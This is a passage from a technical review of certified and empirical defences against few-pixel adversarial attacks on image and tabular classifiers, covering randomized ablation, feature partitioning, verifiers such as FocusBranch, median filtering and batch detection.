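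It matters that the network can tell which pixels are missing. An earlier method replaced the missing pixels with random values, and its median certificates were 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet, where it counted each colour value as a separate pixel.

A certificate guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same, even if the altered input should get a different answer. This is a minor problem for MNIST digits when only 8 pixels change, because the altered digits that people read differently in an experiment by Tramèr and colleagues had about 26 changed pixels on average.

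### How much better can the bound get?

Requiring more than half of the votes after the attack is stricter than necessary, because the right class only has to stay ahead of the runner-up. In the MNIST example, the attacker can at worst move 38% of the votes from the winner to the runner-up, so a lead of more than 76 points is enough. If the winner has 80% and the runner-up 3%, the certificate holds, even though 80% is below the 88% that the simpler rule requires.

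Levine and Feizi mention this second rule but don't use it in their experiments. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) combines it with a better way of estimating the votes for all classes at once. Certified accuracy at five changed pixels is the share of images for which the classifier is right and has a certificate of at least five pixels. It rose from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet.

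Jia and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight, meaning that no one can certify even one more pixel without knowing more about the network that casts the votes. For any larger change, one can construct a network that gives the same votes on the original image but makes the right class lose the vote on the attacked image. For the guarantee that the right class stays among the top few, their bound is within one pixel of the best possible. Larger certificates therefore require a network that votes more accurately, knowledge of how it responds to a changed pixel, or a different way of dividing up the input.

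### Giving each feature a single vote

In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) divide the features into separate blocks, train one small model on each block, and have the models vote. Each feature belongs to only one block, so changing it can affect at most one vote.

Suppose 25 models vote on a loan application, 15 to approve it and 10 to refuse it. Each vote that the attacker flips reduces the lead by two. After two flips the vote is 13 to 12 and the loan is still approved, but a third flip could reverse the decision. The certificate is therefore two features, which is half the five-vote lead, rounded down.

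Unlike randomized ablation, this method needs no random sampling, so its guarantee holds with certainty. The guarantee also covers an attacker who tampers with the same features in the training data, for example by controlling one sensor in a network. The method is up to 3,000 times faster, since ablation may have to classify 100,000 copies of each input.

| Data | Median certificate, feature partition | Median certificate, randomized ablation |
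|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 pixels | 10 pixels |
| MNIST | 12 pixels | 10 pixels |
| Weather records | 4 fields | 1 field |
| Ames housing records | 3 fields | 1 field |

Hammoudeh and Lowd report little or no loss of accuracy compared with ablation. They report higher medians for ablation than Levine and Feizi do, so the figures in this table aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

When there are more than two classes, a run-off can enlarge the certificate. In the run-off, every model votes for one of the two leading classes, so models that had voted for a third class also contribute to the result.

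The method suits tables because it needs no common scale for dollars, years and categories. A designer can also group fields that tend to change together. For example, if a false income changes three fields of a loan record, the lie affects only one vote when all three are in the same block. However, each model uses only the fields in its own block, so no model can learn a rule such as "approve if income is high and the applicant has been in the job for five years" if the two fields are in different blocks.

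### Proving that an existing network is robust

Ablation and feature partition both replace the classifier with a vote. A verifier instead tries to prove that an existing network is robust on a given image. To prove robustness to changes in any five pixels of an MNIST image, it has to cover 2.4 trillion sets, so it can't check them one by one.

Deng and colleagues' verifier, FocusBranch, covers many sets of pixels with a single calculation. It replaces the network with a linear function that never exceeds the true margin, then finds the few-pixel change that lowers this function the most, which it can do without a search. If the function is still positive after that change, the network is safe. If not, FocusBranch splits the problem. For example, it might check, for each pixel, whether the network is safe when the attacker changes that pixel and any four others. One successful proof of this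 kind covers 15.5 billion sets. FocusBranch keeps splitting where the proof fails, and finally passes the remaining sets of five pixels to an exact solver.

For five-pixel changes, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidate cases for fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and 85.9% for convolutional ones, in 151 seconds. The best earlier verifier reached 42.5% and 61.4%. These percentages measure how often the verifier succeeds on the cases it receives, so they aren't robust accuracies. The tests used 13 networks and mostly small grey images, with only ten images from CIFAR-10.

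Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen sped up an earlier verifier by approximating the attacker's options more closely. Verifiers usually need a convex region, so they have to replace the set of images the attacker can produce with a larger set. A box in which every pixel may change fully is simple, but it includes far too many images the attacker can't produce. The smallest convex region instead lets each pixel move through part of its range, as long as the parts add up to at most k full changes. Using this region made the verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest problems. No one has yet verified networks for large photographs in this way.

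### Filtering and detection

A 3 by 3 median filter removes most isolated changed pixels, but an attacker who knows about the filter can group the changes together. Controlling five of the nine values in a window is enough to control their median. If the attacker turns a 5 by 5 square white, the filter restores only its four corners, and the other 21 pixels stay white. One square of that size is enough to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on almost every image, so the filter may offer little protection.

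An attacker who can query the whole system doesn't need to work this out, because the search accounts for the filter automatically. No one appears to have published a test of a median filter against a few-pixel attack designed to account for the filter.

A defender can also try to detect an attack rather than withstand it. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones. It tests whether the network's internal features are more or less spread out than usual, and whether they respond differently to a little random noise. Repeatedly shuffling the two sets together gives a threshold that keeps false alarms at a chosen rate. The test detected almost all batches of ten adversarial images with an L∞ limit of 4/255.

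Zhou and colleagues tested an attack designed to evade their detector, and report that the detector withstood it. But the attacks they describe have L∞ or L2 limits, so the result doesn't apply to an attacker who changes five pixels completely. The detector also tests batches rather than single images. It might detect a black-box search that sends thousands of similar queries, but it would probably miss an attacker who searches on a private copy of the network and submits one altered image among hundreds of ordinary ones. A harmless shift, such as a new camera, can also trigger it.

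### Certificates and attacks on the same data

A certificate gives a lower bound on robustness and an attack gives an upper bound, so the true value lies between them. Levine and Feizi measured both for their MNIST classifier. The median certificate was 8 pixels, while a black-box attack needed a median of 31 on a sample of 275 images. The same attack needed only 9 for an ordinary network. The gap between 8 and 31 is partly due to the certificate, which is calculated as if every copy with a changed pixel voted for the wrong class. The attack probably contributes too, since later searches are much stronger.

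On CIFAR-10, the best figures for five changed pixels come from different classifiers:

| Classifier | Robust accuracy at 5 pixels |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | at most 6.0% |
| L∞-trained network | at most 45.2% |
| L2-trained network | at most 59.6% |
| sAT | at most 71.2% |
| Randomized ablation (Jia and colleagues) | at least 63.6% |

Ablation is certainly more robust here than the ordinary network and the L∞-trained one. Its lead over the L2-trained network is small enough to be due to chance, because the certified figure comes from 500 images. We don't know whether sAT is more robust than ablation, because sAT's true robust accuracy could be well below 71.2%.

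At larger budgets, feature partition looks at least as good as training. Its median certificate of 13 pixels means that half of the CIFAR-10 images are provably safe at that budget, if the median counts misclassified images as failures. The accuracy of sAT under attack is 57.3% at 10 pixels and 45.9% at 15, which suggests that at most about 50% of images are safe at 13.

On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi's classifier is provably right on about 30% of images with 33 pixels changed, while an ordinary ResNet-50 is right on at most 15% with 20 changed. On unaltered images, the ResNet-50 is more accurate.
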